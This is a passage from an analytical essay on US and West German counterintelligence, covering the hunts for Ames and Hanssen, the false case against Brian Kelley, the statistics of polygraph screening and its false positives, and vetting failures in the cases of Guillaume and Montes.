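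The search almost stopped between 1988 and 1990. It picked up again in April 1991, when the CIA and FBI agreed to work together and each assigned two people to it. By August they had identified 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and picked 29 for priority attention. They admitted that they chose the 29 more by judgment than by method. The FBI agents, who knew few of the employees, chose mainly by access. The CIA officers often knew the employees personally and concentrated on problem officers or on people who gave them "just some kind of vibes".

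If exactly one of the 198 people on the long list was the mole, a name drawn from it at random had a 0.5 percent chance of being his. The shortlist of 29 included Ames, so a random draw from it had a 3.4 percent chance of picking him. That was nearly seven times better, but still far too low to justify an accusation. Every member of the team listed Ames, although some were more suspicious of other people.

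Ames stood out because of his money. In November 1989 a colleague reported that Ames had seemed to have little when he left for a post in Rome in 1986 but was now living far beyond his salary. He had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. The FBI later worked out that he spent at least $1,397,300 between April 1985 and November 1993, more than four times his take-home pay.

Unexplained wealth was weak evidence on its own, as the CIA had recently learned. In 1988 its Office of Security investigated another Soviet Division employee, who had known of some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph tests and was spending much more than the job paid. The employee showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year, and the CIA still removed the employee from sensitive work.

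Ames also said, falsely, that his money came from his wife's family in Colombia. The colleague who reported him knew the couple well enough to doubt this. In July 1991 a CIA officer went to Bogotá and reported, on very limited information, that the family was prominent and financially stable, which seemed to support Ames's story.

Ames passed two polygraph tests after he began spying. In May 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried about being approached in Rome, and the examiner accepted this. When FBI specialists read the charts in 1993, they thought he had also reacted deceptively to questions about disclosing secrets.

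In April 1991, Ames reacted to a polygraph question about hidden contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped the test and called him back four days later, when a different examiner passed him. Neither examiner had the results of a thorough background investigation that the Office of Security finished on the day of the first session, in which a colleague said he would not be surprised if Ames proved to be a spy. The first examiner noted that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The investigators nonetheless became less suspicious of Ames after he passed, and that autumn they put the inquiry into him on hold.

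The team resumed its inquiry into Ames's finances in the spring of 1992 and asked his banks and credit card companies for records. The Ameses were charging up to $30,000 a month to their cards. Since 1985, his accounts had received about $1 million by wire transfer and more than $500,000 in cash. The team compared the dates of the deposits with those of his meetings with Chuvakhin, and in August 1992 found that many matched.

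The timing of Ames's deposits was much stronger evidence than his wealth alone. An inheritance, or smuggling emeralds or drugs out of Colombia, could explain the wealth, but neither would explain why the deposits followed his lunches with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI counted more than 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, a period of about 425 days. With 14 meetings, a deposit made on a random date has at most a 10 percent chance of falling on the day of a meeting or in the two days after it. The chance that five unrelated deposits would all do so is about 1 in 100,000. The published accounts do not give the number of matches, so five is only an illustration, but even a few matches would rule out coincidence for most purposes.

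The comparison needed records from both agencies. Ames had stopped filing reports on most of his meetings, and a search at FBI headquarters found no record of those meetings. The FBI's Washington field office had records of many contacts that he never reported, but nobody looked there until well into 1992.

The team was fairly sure of Ames by October 1992, but its final report the following March listed him among some 40 people with access and did not say he was the leading suspect. The FBI then began surveillance. According to the CIA Inspector General, officials became certain only in September 1993, when a search of Ames's rubbish uncovered a note to the Russians. A search of his house in October uncovered computer files about his payments and his communications with the KGB. He pleaded guilty in April 1994.

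### Why it took almost nine years

The CIA Inspector General blames the stalled financial inquiry for at least two years of the delay. A single investigator handled the inquiry. In January 1990 he received Treasury records of three large cash transactions by Ames, but he soon left for a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad on other leads. In August 1990 a defector described an unnamed mole with expensive tastes whom the KGB had supposedly recruited in the 1970s. The CIA and FBI spent more than a year on that lead before they judged it unreliable.

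Memories of Angleton also had some effect. The CIA Inspector General thought that counterintelligence at the agency had never recovered its legitimacy after Angleton's excesses. But he also complained that the "Angleton Syndrome" had become a canard that people used to play down counterintelligence. Officers who disliked being investigated could cite a real scandal as a reason not to be.

In 1986 a presidential advisory board that reviewed the Howard case found the Soviet Division unable to "think the unthinkable", that one of its own might be a spy. Casey rebuked the head of clandestine operations for this in June, with little effect. The reluctance is understandable after HONETOL, but it is much harder to say how many years it added to the search. Some senior managers said they had kept their distance from the search because they were suspects themselves, and others wanted a tiny team so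 that the mole would not hear of it. Neither reason depends on what Angleton had done. The FBI had no comparable scandal over a hunt among its own staff, yet it was even less willing to suspect them.

### Hanssen and the missing access list

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) divides Hanssen's spying into three periods. He worked for the GRU from 1979 to 1981, when his wife caught him in their basement reading a GRU message. He volunteered to the KGB in October 1985, stopped spying in December 1991, and started again in 1999. He never gave his name in the letters and packages he sent the Russians.

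Within two months of approaching the KGB, Hanssen had named the FBI's two most important Soviet sources, the KGB officers Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had already named both in June, so two men in different agencies had independently betrayed the same sources. Finding either spy could explain the deaths of Motorin and Martynov, leaving investigators with less reason to look for the other spy.

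The FBI learned in late 1986 that the Soviets had arrested both officers, and it set up a six-person task force. Document controls were poor and staff routinely discussed cases with colleagues who had no need to know, so the task force could not work out who in the bureau had known about the officers, and it investigated nobody. In September 1987 it reported no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, but it had no means of finding any.

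Two more studies also failed to identify Hanssen. One team examined old allegations in date order and had covered only the 1950s and 1960s by late 1988. The FBI abandoned the project the next summer. The other team reviewed more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986. Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones, but the team suggested that a mole in the CIA was the more likely cause.

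The FBI also had leads to Hanssen himself. In 1990 his brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor in Chicago that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash, and the supervisor did nothing. In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer refused his package, Russia protested to the US government, and the FBI investigated without identifying him. Hanssen followed the investigation on the bureau's computer system.

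Hanssen later searched the system for his name, his address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only when it already had an allegation against someone. A separate review by the Webster commission, summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals*, also found that the bureau had missed repeated warnings that could have led to his arrest years earlier.

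Hanssen never took a polygraph in his 25 years at the FBI. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random testing, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives.

### The case against Brian Kelley

After Ames, the FBI looked for another mole, who was reportedly even more damaging. It decided early that this person worked for the CIA, and it settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who is not named in the public summary by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. The Inspector General thought the choice of lead suspect was understandable given what the FBI knew at the time. The FBI's treatment of Kelley over the following years is harder to defend.

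The squad became convinced that Kelley was the mole, although an extensive investigation produced no conclusive evidence of espionage. The squad relied partly on behaviour that the inspector general calls ambiguous and sometimes suspicious. It also believed that an objective, scientific process had selected him, so his position at the top of the list seemed to be evidence in itself.

Ambiguous clues can mislead investigators when they pile up. Suppose a squad finds ten clues and treats each as 1.5 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. Together they raise the odds of guilt almost 58-fold. But if innocent officers in the same job behave the same way just as often, the correct factor for each clue is 1, and all ten should leave the odds unchanged.

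The FBI eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report and asked whether the department could prosecute Kelley. In the report, the FBI expressed no doubt that he was a spy, although several of its senior managers had serious doubts and expected prosecutors to decline the case. The FBI also left out weaknesses in its evidence, so the department's lawyers could not judge the case properly. They never charged him, and the FBI later exonerated him.

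The mistake also helped bring the real spy back to spying. In the spring of 1999 Hanssen came across the investigation on the FBI's computer system and learned Kelley's name within a day. He decided to warn the KGB to "save" Kelley. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General gives this discovery and Hanssen's debts as the two reasons he resumed spying after a break of more than seven years.

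### Sources inside the KGB

In late 2000, while prosecutors were still reviewing the case against Kelley, the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. The public summary leaves out who supplied it and in what form. The full report remains classified, mainly to protect sources. One of its published recommendations is that the FBI put more effort into recruiting officers of hostile services who are likely to know about moles.

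The Howard case shows how quickly such a source can expose a spy. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected on 1 August 1985 and reported that he had seen cables about a former CIA employee codenamed Robert. The CIA soon worked out that Robert was Howard, about eight months after Howard's first presumed meeting with the KGB. The search for Ames would take far longer. Unlike most of Golitsyn's accusations, Yurchenko's report concerned a particular person in documents he had read.

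But the rival service may also notice that it has lost someone. The KGB warned Howard that an officer who knew about him was missing, and in September he escaped FBI surveillance and fled to the Soviet Union. Ames was one of the three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko was revealing. Nothing suggests that Yurchenko knew about Ames, but if he had, Ames might have been one of the officers he told.

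Reliable sources were also hard to find. In 1987 the CIA and FBI began trying to recruit Soviet officers who might know the cause of the losses, but by 1994 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered the results marginal. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad passed on a KGB officer's supposed report of a Soviet-born mole. The investigators pursued it at once, then found that their colleague had probably invented it to advance his career or make money.

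Investigators need to check a lead from inside the rival service against evidence that the source could not have arranged. Once the FBI had Hanssen's name, it lured him back to headquarters with a senior post so that it could watch him. On 12 February 2001, agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a dead drop, a hiding place where spies exchange packages without meeting. Six days later, he left a package at another dead drop, and FBI agents arrested him.

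### Why the FBI was right about Ames and wrong about Kelley

The investigators who caught Ames compiled a detailed chronology and made a comprehensive computer search only for him. He was also the only one of the 29 people on the shortlist whose financial records they obtained. If the mole had been a more frugal person on that list, they might well have missed him. The FBI also concentrated on one man, Kelley, so concentration alone can't explain why its investigation went wrong.

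The inquiry into Ames's bank accounts could have cleared him, as a similar inquiry had cleared his colleague in 1988. The FBI's investigation of Kelley found nothing conclusive, which should have counted in his favour. If an investigation that thorough would expose a guilty man four times out of five, and the FBI began with a 50 percent belief in Kelley's guilt, finding nothing should have reduced that belief to about 17 percent. Instead, the squad became more certain he was guilty, much as Angleton had become more certain when evidence failed to appear.

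The FBI had also left the guilty man off its list. The joint team's report of March 1993 named about 40 CIA employees with access and gave no comparable list for the FBI. During the search for the mole who turned out to be Hanssen, the bureau never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one of them. If there was an even chance that the mole worked at the FBI, remaining on the narrowed list could not reasonably have made any CIA officer more than 50 percent likely to be guilty.

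| | Search for Ames | Search for Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| Start of spying | April 1985 | November 1979 |
| Firm identification | September 1993 | Late 2000 |
| Time to discovery | About 8 years 5 months | About 21 years |
| Access list | 198 CIA employees, then a shortlist of 29 | No usable list of FBI employees |
| Innocent people under individual investigation | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| Evidence that settled the case | Note in his rubbish, then files on his computer | Information received in 2000, then the exchange at the dead drops |

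The counts of innocent people are minimums. A related CIA inquiry in 1988 into an office of 90 people identified ten suspects, and the investigator complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. He could not connect any of the ten to the losses.

Hanssen was also inactive for long periods. He spied for about nine of the 21 years, roughly as long as Ames. While he was inactive he betrayed no new operations, so investigators had no fresh losses to compare with the old ones, and the records and memories of who had known what in 1985 got worse.

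## Polygraph screening and the arithmetic of rare spies

Polygraph screening requires no lead, unlike the searches for Ames and Hanssen, which began after agents died and operations failed. An agency tests everyone who has access to certain secrets, typically every few years, hoping to catch spies early or deter them. The FBI's leaders refused to screen their own staff until after Hanssen's arrest because they feared false positives. Their fear was well founded, but it did not justify neglecting the bureau's other safeguards.

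### What the test measures

A polygraph records breathing with sensors on the chest and abdomen, sweating with electrodes on the fingertips or palm, and blood pressure and heart rate with a cuff on the upper arm, according to *Prepared Statement of Mark S. Zaid, Esq* (Zaid, 2001). Zaid, a lawyer who was then suing three federal agencies over their polygraph tests, wrote the statement for a Senate hearing. The examiner compares the reactions to different questions and infers whether the person is lying. But no bodily reaction is unique to lying. A truthful person who is afraid of being disbelieved can have the same racing heart as a liar who is afraid of being caught.

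How well a polygraph test works also depends on the question. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a National Research Council committee of scientists, contrasts tests about a known event with screening. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. A screening examiner has no known event to ask about, so he asks something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An official who once talked too freely at dinner may not know whether his honest answer is yes. Tests of job applicants are even harder to interpret, because the agency wants to predict future spying from past behaviour such as drug use.

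A strong reaction therefore shows at most that a question disturbed the person, not that he met a foreign officer or passed on a document. The council also cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars when others already believe them guilty, which is a particular worry in a molehunt.

Some critics of screening favour a different use of the same equipment, the guilty-knowledge test. Eggen and Vedantam (2006), in *CIA, FBI Defend Test's Use in Probes*, give the example of a bank robbery. The examiner asks whether the robber took $10, $1,000 or $10,000, and only someone who knows the answer has reason to react to the right amount. William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, told them that such tests are far more reliable but that the federal government refuses to use them. The tests would be hard to adapt to screening, where there is no known crime to ask about.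 Even in a molehunt, dozens of innocent colleagues may know the details of a betrayed operation.

### The National Research Council's estimate

The council's review grew out of the case of Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist whom the government accused of taking weapon secrets for China. Prosecutors later dropped all but one charge. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003) reports that the department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began developing its first screening programme in March 1999, for about 800 employees. Congress made testing compulsory that October and extended it to 13,000 people, then to about 20,000 the following year. The department asked for a scientific review after the programme had become law.

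The committee based its estimate of accuracy on 57 studies, all of specific incidents. Most used mock crimes, in which volunteers commit a pretend offence and then lie about it. Only four also included general questions like those used in screening. Researchers know who is guilty of a mock crime, but a volunteer who fails the test doesn't lose his career or his freedom. Field studies involve real consequences, but the researchers often can't establish the truth independently. If they rely on confessions, for instance, they will miss liars who pass the test and therefore never confess.

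The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents perform much better than chance but far from perfectly, at least on people not trained to beat them. It thought the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in the field, and that accuracy in screening was even lower.

The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the research gives reason to expect. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar produces a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The agency must also choose how suspicious a chart has to be for the person to fail. The table gives the council's figures for a sensitive threshold and a strict one.

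| | Sensitive: fail | Sensitive: pass | Strict: fail | Strict: pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees | 1,598 | 8,392 | 39 | 9,951 |
| Total | 1,606 | 8,394 | 41 | 9,959 |
| Share who are spies | 0.5% | 0.02% | 4.9% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive threshold, precision is 8/1,606, or 0.5 percent, and the agency accuses about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The strict threshold raises precision to 2/41, or 4.9 percent, but eight of the ten spies pass. It classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but clearing all 10,000 without testing anyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

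Passing the strict test is very weak evidence of loyalty, because it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Passing the sensitive test is better evidence, since it lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,200, but an agency that uses this test has to fail a sixth of its staff.

More favourable estimates of accuracy hardly change the result. *Responses of Richard W. Keifer to the written questions* (Keifer, 2001), by a past president of the American Polygraph Association, cites a Defense Department study in which examiners correctly identified 98 percent of people assigned to be guilty and 83.3 percent of those assigned to be innocent. At those rates, screening the same 10,000 employees would catch nearly all ten spies and flag about 1,670 loyal people, a precision of 0.6 percent. Zaid cites a government study of screening tests in which as many as 66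 percent of the guilty passed. The two sides disagree widely about how many spies the polygraph would miss, but by either estimate nearly everyone who fails would be innocent.

The test would be more useful after other evidence had narrowed the list of suspects. On the 1991 shortlist of 29 CIA employees that included Ames, the sensitive threshold would have given a precision of about 15 percent. At that precision, a failed test might justify checking someone's bank records sooner, but it would not have led investigators to Ames's records, because he had passed.

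The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department eventually took much of this advice. On 30 October 2006 it stopped using the test to screen applicants and employees unless it had a specific reason to test them (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*). The CIA and FBI continued to screen with the polygraph.

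### Countermeasures

A spy can try to control the reactions a polygraph records, either physically or by what he thinks about during the questions. The council found that some of these countermeasures apparently work in the laboratory, but it could not establish whether they would fool an examiner trained to look for them. Its main concern was that the most dangerous spies have the strongest motive to learn these techniques and a foreign intelligence service to teach them.

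Training of this kind lowers the detection rate without reducing false accusations. If it halved detection at the sensitive threshold, the agency would catch four spies instead of eight and still accuse 1,598 loyal employees.

The polygraph's record with double agents is mixed. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan 2017), a former CIA examiner's defence of the test, credits examiners with uncovering a large double-agent operation during the Korean War. Zaid describes about thirty Cubans who passed extensive tests while supposedly spying for the CIA in the 1980s. A Cuban intelligence officer later defected and revealed that all of them were working for Havana. Zaid doesn't say whether they had used countermeasures, and they may simply have had poor examiners. American officials have also passed while spying. Ames did so twice, and Ana Montes, a Cuban spy at the Defense Intelligence Agency, did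 so the only time she took the test.

### Unresolved cases at the CIA after 1994

After Ames's arrest, the CIA and FBI reviewed the polygraph records of a large number of CIA employees and found many that looked suspicious. *Statement of Jeffrey H. Smith before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Smith, 2001) describes what followed, drawing partly on Washington Post reports. Smith had chaired a panel that reviewed the Ames case for the CIA's director. A 1994 law required the CIA to refer such cases to the FBI, which opened criminal investigations. Some uncovered serious problems. In others, the only evidence was a "significant physiological response" to a question, and the FBI held many of these cases for long periods before returning them so the officers could resume their careers.

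Zaid told the same Senate hearing in April 2001 that more than 300 CIA employees were still in this position. They could not win promotion or take a post abroad, which practically ended the careers of officers in clandestine operations. His figure is a critic's estimate, but Smith, who supported polygraph testing, described the same pattern. Anyone whose case dated from the first reviews would have been waiting six or seven years.

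The referral rule was a sensible response to the Ames case, in which the two agencies had failed to share what they knew. It worked badly here because, unlike a suspicious bank deposit, quickened breathing during a question about foreign contacts gave the FBI nothing to investigate. According to Zaid, the bureau gave these cases low priority for that reason. Smith says the CIA later introduced procedures to protect people's careers while the FBI investigated.

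Routine polygraphs did contribute to one important success in those years by alerting the CIA to Harold Nicholson, an officer the FBI arrested in 1996 for spying for Russia, according to Government Executive's *The Need to Know* (1997). One spy against Zaid's 300 unresolved cases gives a precision of about 0.3 percent, close to the council's figure for the sensitive threshold. The comparison is very rough, since the 300 exclude everyone whose case the FBI had already closed, and nobody proved that all 300 were innocent.

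Zaid also alleges that examiners failed some people deliberately. CIA examiners reportedly told the Justice Department in 1997 and 1998 that managers had instructed them to fail certain employees. Zaid quotes a CIA memo written two weeks before Adam Ciralsky, a staff lawyer, took his last test. Its writer predicted that afterwards "it looks like we'll be waving goodbye to our friend". If the memo means what it appears to, the agency was using a polygraph to support a decision it had already made, as it had with Nosenko.

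### The FBI after Hanssen

In January 1995, well before the FBI widened its polygraph screening, agent Mark Mallah took a routine test. He was under no suspicion, but the examiner accused him of deception about contacts with foreign officials. According to Zaid, the FBI put him on leave, searched his home, watched him around the clock for two months and questioned his friends and family. One agent told Mallah's brother he was certain Mallah was guilty. After five months Mallah got his badge and top secret clearance back, but the investigation continued until September 1996. It ended in a censure and a two-week suspension over minor administrative matters, and he resigned.

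Hanssen's arrest in 2001 overcame the FBI's resistance. By 2005 the bureau had increased the number of positions subject to random and periodic testing from about 550 to 18,384, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Use of Polygraph Examinations in the Department of Justice* (2006). It carried out 4,721 of these tests in fiscal years 2002 through 2005. Officials said they had never dismissed an employee solely for failing one, and that some employees with inconclusive or deceptive results had gone back to work after an investigation found nothing.

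Very few people failed the early tests. In April 2002 the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, said that under 1 percent of some 700 people tested needed further investigation, and that the bureau had "some assurance" about the rest (Dawn's *FBI probing staffers who fail lie test*). Officials quoted in Fox News' *FBI cleans house in aftermath of Hanssen* mentioned possible problems with about ten employees but no new espionage suspects.

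Mueller's assurance meant little, because a failure rate below 1 percent suggests a threshold near the strict one in the council's example, where most spies pass. In that example, 16 percent of employees fail at the sensitive threshold and 0.4 percent at the strict one. FBI examiners also tried to resolve suspicious reactions in an interview before reporting them. This spares some innocent people an investigation, but it also gives a spy the chance to explain them away, as Ames did in 1986.

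Applicants fared much worse. The FBI's security director told Eggen and Vedantam that about a quarter fail each year. At that rate, about 5,800 of the 23,310 applicants tested in the same four years would have failed. The FBI says that admissions confirmed over half of its findings of deception, which could still leave nearly 3,000 people who failed without admitting anything. The bureau normally rejects such applicants, although they can appeal. Iacono also noticed that tests rarely find problems among senior staff, and asked what would happen to the career of an examiner who failed the director of the CIA. Some of the gap in failure rates may be real, because applicants face more questions about drugs.

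Investigations of employees remained slow. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Response to Unresolved Results* (2018) examined cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. In 53 cases that the inspector general could time, the FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate an employee's unresolved polygraph test and decide on the employee's clearance. The investigation alone took from 9 to 940 days. The CIA had frozen people's careers while it waited, but the FBI let most of the employees keep their access to sensitive information, which the inspector general criticised as a security risk. With precision as low as the council's, however, suspending all of them would remove scores of loyal employees for each spy.

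### The case for screening

Supporters of screening can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it leaves out the polygraph's main strength, getting people to talk. Charles Phalen, the FBI's security director in 2006, called the polygraph the bureau's most effective tool for identifying disqualifying behaviour. Alan Zelicoff, a former scientist at Sandia National Laboratories and a critic of the test, described to Eggen and Vedantam how this works. The examiner looks at the chart for a long time, sighs, reports a strange reading on one question, and offers to switch off the machine so that the person can get something off his chest.

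These admissions are real information that an ordinary interview might not produce. But they depend more on belief in the machine than on its accuracy. Zaid tells of police officers who got confessions with a photocopier that printed an accusation of lying. An applicant who believes in the test may confess to smoking marijuana at college, but a spy has much less reason to confess if his foreign handlers have told him how unreliable the polygraph is. The council also found no agency with clear criteria for what a screening test should uncover, so an examiner who elicits a confession about drugs may count it as a success even if he was looking for spies.

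The argument from deterrence is stronger, and the council accepted that screening probably deters some people. If the prospect of a strict test dissuaded three of the ten spies in the council's example, deterrence would prevent more espionage than the test detects. The evidence can only be indirect because nobody can count the people who decided not to spy. Ames started spying although the CIA routinely tested its staff, but his case is little evidence of how many others were deterred.

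The polygraph deters would-be spies only if they believe it works, but the same belief makes their colleagues careless. Smith recalls that before Ames's arrest many CIA officers thought there could never be a spy among them, largely because they all took polygraphs. The council warned that such confidence could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An agency can reduce this danger by treating a pass as almost worthless in its own investigations, but it would have to keep fairly quiet about this to preserve the deterrent.

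Finally, supporters say that the polygraph is only one tool among several. T.V. O'Malley, then president of the American Polygraph Association, compared it to a mammogram, which is imperfect but still useful. The council had considered the medical comparison and noted that a doctor can follow a suspicious mammogram with a more accurate test, such as a biopsy, but an agency has no equivalent for a suspicious polygraph. It has to investigate the person's life. If an agency screened the 10,000 employees in the council's example every five years at the sensitive threshold, and each investigation took as long as the FBI's, it would have about 310 of them under investigation at any time to find eight spies in five years.

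Smith conceded that if the government had never begun using the polygraph, there would be a strong case for not starting. In 1988, Congress had barred most private employers from requiring polygraph tests, after hearing how employers abused them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Issues Surrounding the Use of Polygraphs* (2002) notes that the law exempted federal, state and local government.

### Leak inquiries in 2025 and 2026

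Brian O'Neill (2026) writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* that the polygraph remains central to security clearances in many US agencies. He took about a dozen tests in 27 years at the CIA, and he knows of clearances that agencies halted over a strong reaction although nobody ever documented any disqualifying behaviour. He adds that a 2019 assessment reached the same conclusion about the science as the council had. *Failing a Polygraph and Keeping Your Job*, a guide on the ClearedJobs.net blog, points out that the federal directive on clearances also tells officials to resolve any doubt "in favor of the national security". An unexplained reaction can therefore harm someone even where the rules forbid punishing them for the test result alone.

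Officials have also used polygraphs to find people who talk to journalists. In April 2025 national security agencies were stepping up leak inquiries, sometimes with polygraphs, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Using Polygraphs to Find Leakers* (2025). In the summer of 2026 investigators tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the most senior US military officers, over leaks about munitions shortages during the Iran war (Swan, Entous and Haberman, *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*). One official quoted in CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* said there was also concern that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service. Two others said nobody had failed the questions about leaking.

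These tests had two advantages over routine screening: they concerned a known disclosure, and very few people had access to the information. Even so, the clean result should not have reassured the Pentagon much. At the council's sensitive threshold, about 8 of 50 innocent people would fail. Since nobody failed, the threshold used was probably one that flags far fewer people, at which four out of five guilty people pass. If the chance that the leaker was among the 50 was even before the tests, the result should have lowered it only to about 44 percent. If the test could catch half of all leakers without flagging anyone innocent, the chance would still be one in three.

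## Guillaume, Montes and Rocha: advisers who passed vetting

Besides the polygraph, vetting relies on records and on what other people say about a candidate. Günter Guillaume, an aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, passed vetting while serving East Germany. Ana Montes, the leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), and Victor Manuel Rocha, a US ambassador, passed it while serving Cuba. All three resemble the hypothetical foreign ministry adviser more closely than Ames or Hanssen does, because their jobs brought them close to policymakers.

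### What vetting checks

An applicant for a security clearance fills in a form about identity, education, jobs, money, travel and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with official records, search the files of police and security agencies, and interview former employers and colleagues. An adjudicator then decides whether their findings justify refusing the clearance.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), a heavily redacted account of the Montes case, describes the American vetting rules of her time. A first investigation covered the previous 10 to 15 years. A reinvestigation followed every five years and covered only the time since the last one. Each year in between, a supervisor certified that he knew of no security problems, such as alcohol abuse, debts, trouble with the police or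 foreign contacts. West German officials checked anyone due to handle classified documents against card indexes, and made further inquiries for the higher levels of secrecy. This procedure still rested on administrative rules when parliament took up a vetting law in 1993, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (1993).

The US government has since been replacing the five-yearly reinvestigation with continuous vetting, in which computers continually check criminal, financial and other records for new entries about cleared staff. Security officers therefore hear of an arrest or a bankruptcy sooner. But the checks can only detect what somebody has entered in a database, and agreeing over dinner to help a foreign government creates no entry. A provenance audit of a language model has the same limit, since it can only examine recorded changes.

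Financial checks are also less useful than the Ames case suggests. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, found that 68 percent of the 67 offenders who began in 1990 or later received no payment. The authorities stopped 19 of the 67 before they passed on any information. Even if all 19 were among the unpaid, about 40 percent of the group passed on information without being paid, so searching their bank accounts could not have revealed a payment.

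### Guillaume in the chancellor's office

In May 1956, East German intelligence sent Guillaume and his wife Christel to West Berlin, and they flew on to the Federal Republic. The Bundestag's *Bericht, den die Kommission „Vorbeugender Geheimschutz" über die Prüfung von Sicherheitsfragen*, the report of a commission that the government appointed in 1974, covers his career from then on. The couple did not go through a refugee reception camp. They moved in with Christel's mother in Frankfurt and four months later applied in writing for permission to stay.

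Over the next 13 years Guillaume ran a copying business, helped in his mother-in-law's coffee shop and took photographs for the Social Democratic Party. By 1964 he was managing the party's Frankfurt branch, and in 1968 he joined the city council. In the 1969 election he looked after the constituency of Georg Leber, a federal minister, who won an unusually large share of the vote. Anyone who asked about Guillaume in Frankfurt would have heard sincere praise for work he had really done. His earlier life was harder to check because the records and most of the witnesses were in East Germany. The commission found that he had given contradictory accounts of his training and jobs there.

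When Brandt's government took office in 1969, a department head in the Chancellery wanted someone to deal with trade unions and employers' associations, and recommended Guillaume, whom he knew. On 11 November the head of the Chancellery met Guillaume and agreed, without conditions, that he would start on 1 January. The office did not begin its security check until 4 December. Six days later the staff council refused its consent, objecting that his only experience was a party career and that the office seemed to be favouring him for political reasons. Managers drafted a reply but held it back because the security check had by then raised doubts too. Having already promised him the job, they had a reason to hope the doubts would prove unfounded.

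Guillaume got his clearance and became one of Brandt's personal aides. Parliament later asked whether anyone had followed up possible signs that he had been an agent while working for an East Berlin publisher in the 1950s. The commission's report to the Bundestag has a separate section on information the vetters had but did not use.

Historians generally date the decisive suspicion to the spring of 1973, when West German counterintelligence linked Guillaume to East German radio messages it had intercepted in the 1950s. The messages showed that an agent existed but were weak evidence for a court, and the authorities left Guillaume in his post for about eleven months while they looked for stronger evidence. The parliamentary inquiry's report, *Bericht und Antrag des 2. Untersuchungsausschusses* (Hirsch and Gerster, 1975), records that the federal prosecutor opened a case on 7 March 1974. Guillaume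 was arrested on 24 April, and Brandt resigned on 6 May, taking political responsibility for negligence in the affair.

Parliament had asked the inquiry how much Guillaume knew of the chancellor's intentions, but the inquiry's members unanimously declined to examine this, to avoid influencing Guillaume's trial. Their report therefore gives no basis for saying that he changed any of Brandt's policies. His largest known effect on West German politics came from his exposure. East Germany can hardly have wanted this, since Brandt had done more than any previous chancellor to improve relations with it.

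### Montes at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Montes was a paralegal at the Justice Department and a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University when Cuban intelligence found her. She was angry about US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In the summer of 1984 a fellow student asked her to translate some news articles for friends. In December she had dinner in New York with one of the friends, a Cuban intelligence officer, and agreed to help. She secretly traveled to Cuba the following March and applied to DIA in June.

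DIA hired Montes in September 1985 based on an FBI investigation from 1980, an interview and a partial check of agency files. The FBI had reported that she was loyal, and it was probably right at the time. DIA began a new investigation that October and finished it in June 1986. By then she had had access to highly restricted intelligence for four months under a waiver, because her office was short of people who could work on El Salvador.

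The new investigation produced a warning. An official suggested that Montes was disloyal because she opposed US policy in Nicaragua. She replied that a citizen was entitled to disagree with the government. In July a security official ordered a written referral that could have led to her dismissal while she was on probation, but the office dropped it after being advised that the case was too weak.

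Although the accusation was true, the advice was defensible. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, most students and professors around Montes at Johns Hopkins held similar views. Suppose that one in five loyal analysts of Latin America objected to the policy, that every analyst working for Cuba did, and that one analyst in 1,000 was working for Cuba. An objection would then raise the chance that an analyst was a spy from 0.1 to about 0.5 percent. If DIA dismissed everyone who objected, it would lose about 200 loyal analysts for each spy it removed. Montes later said the interview had made her realise that she had to be much more careful about expressing her opinions.

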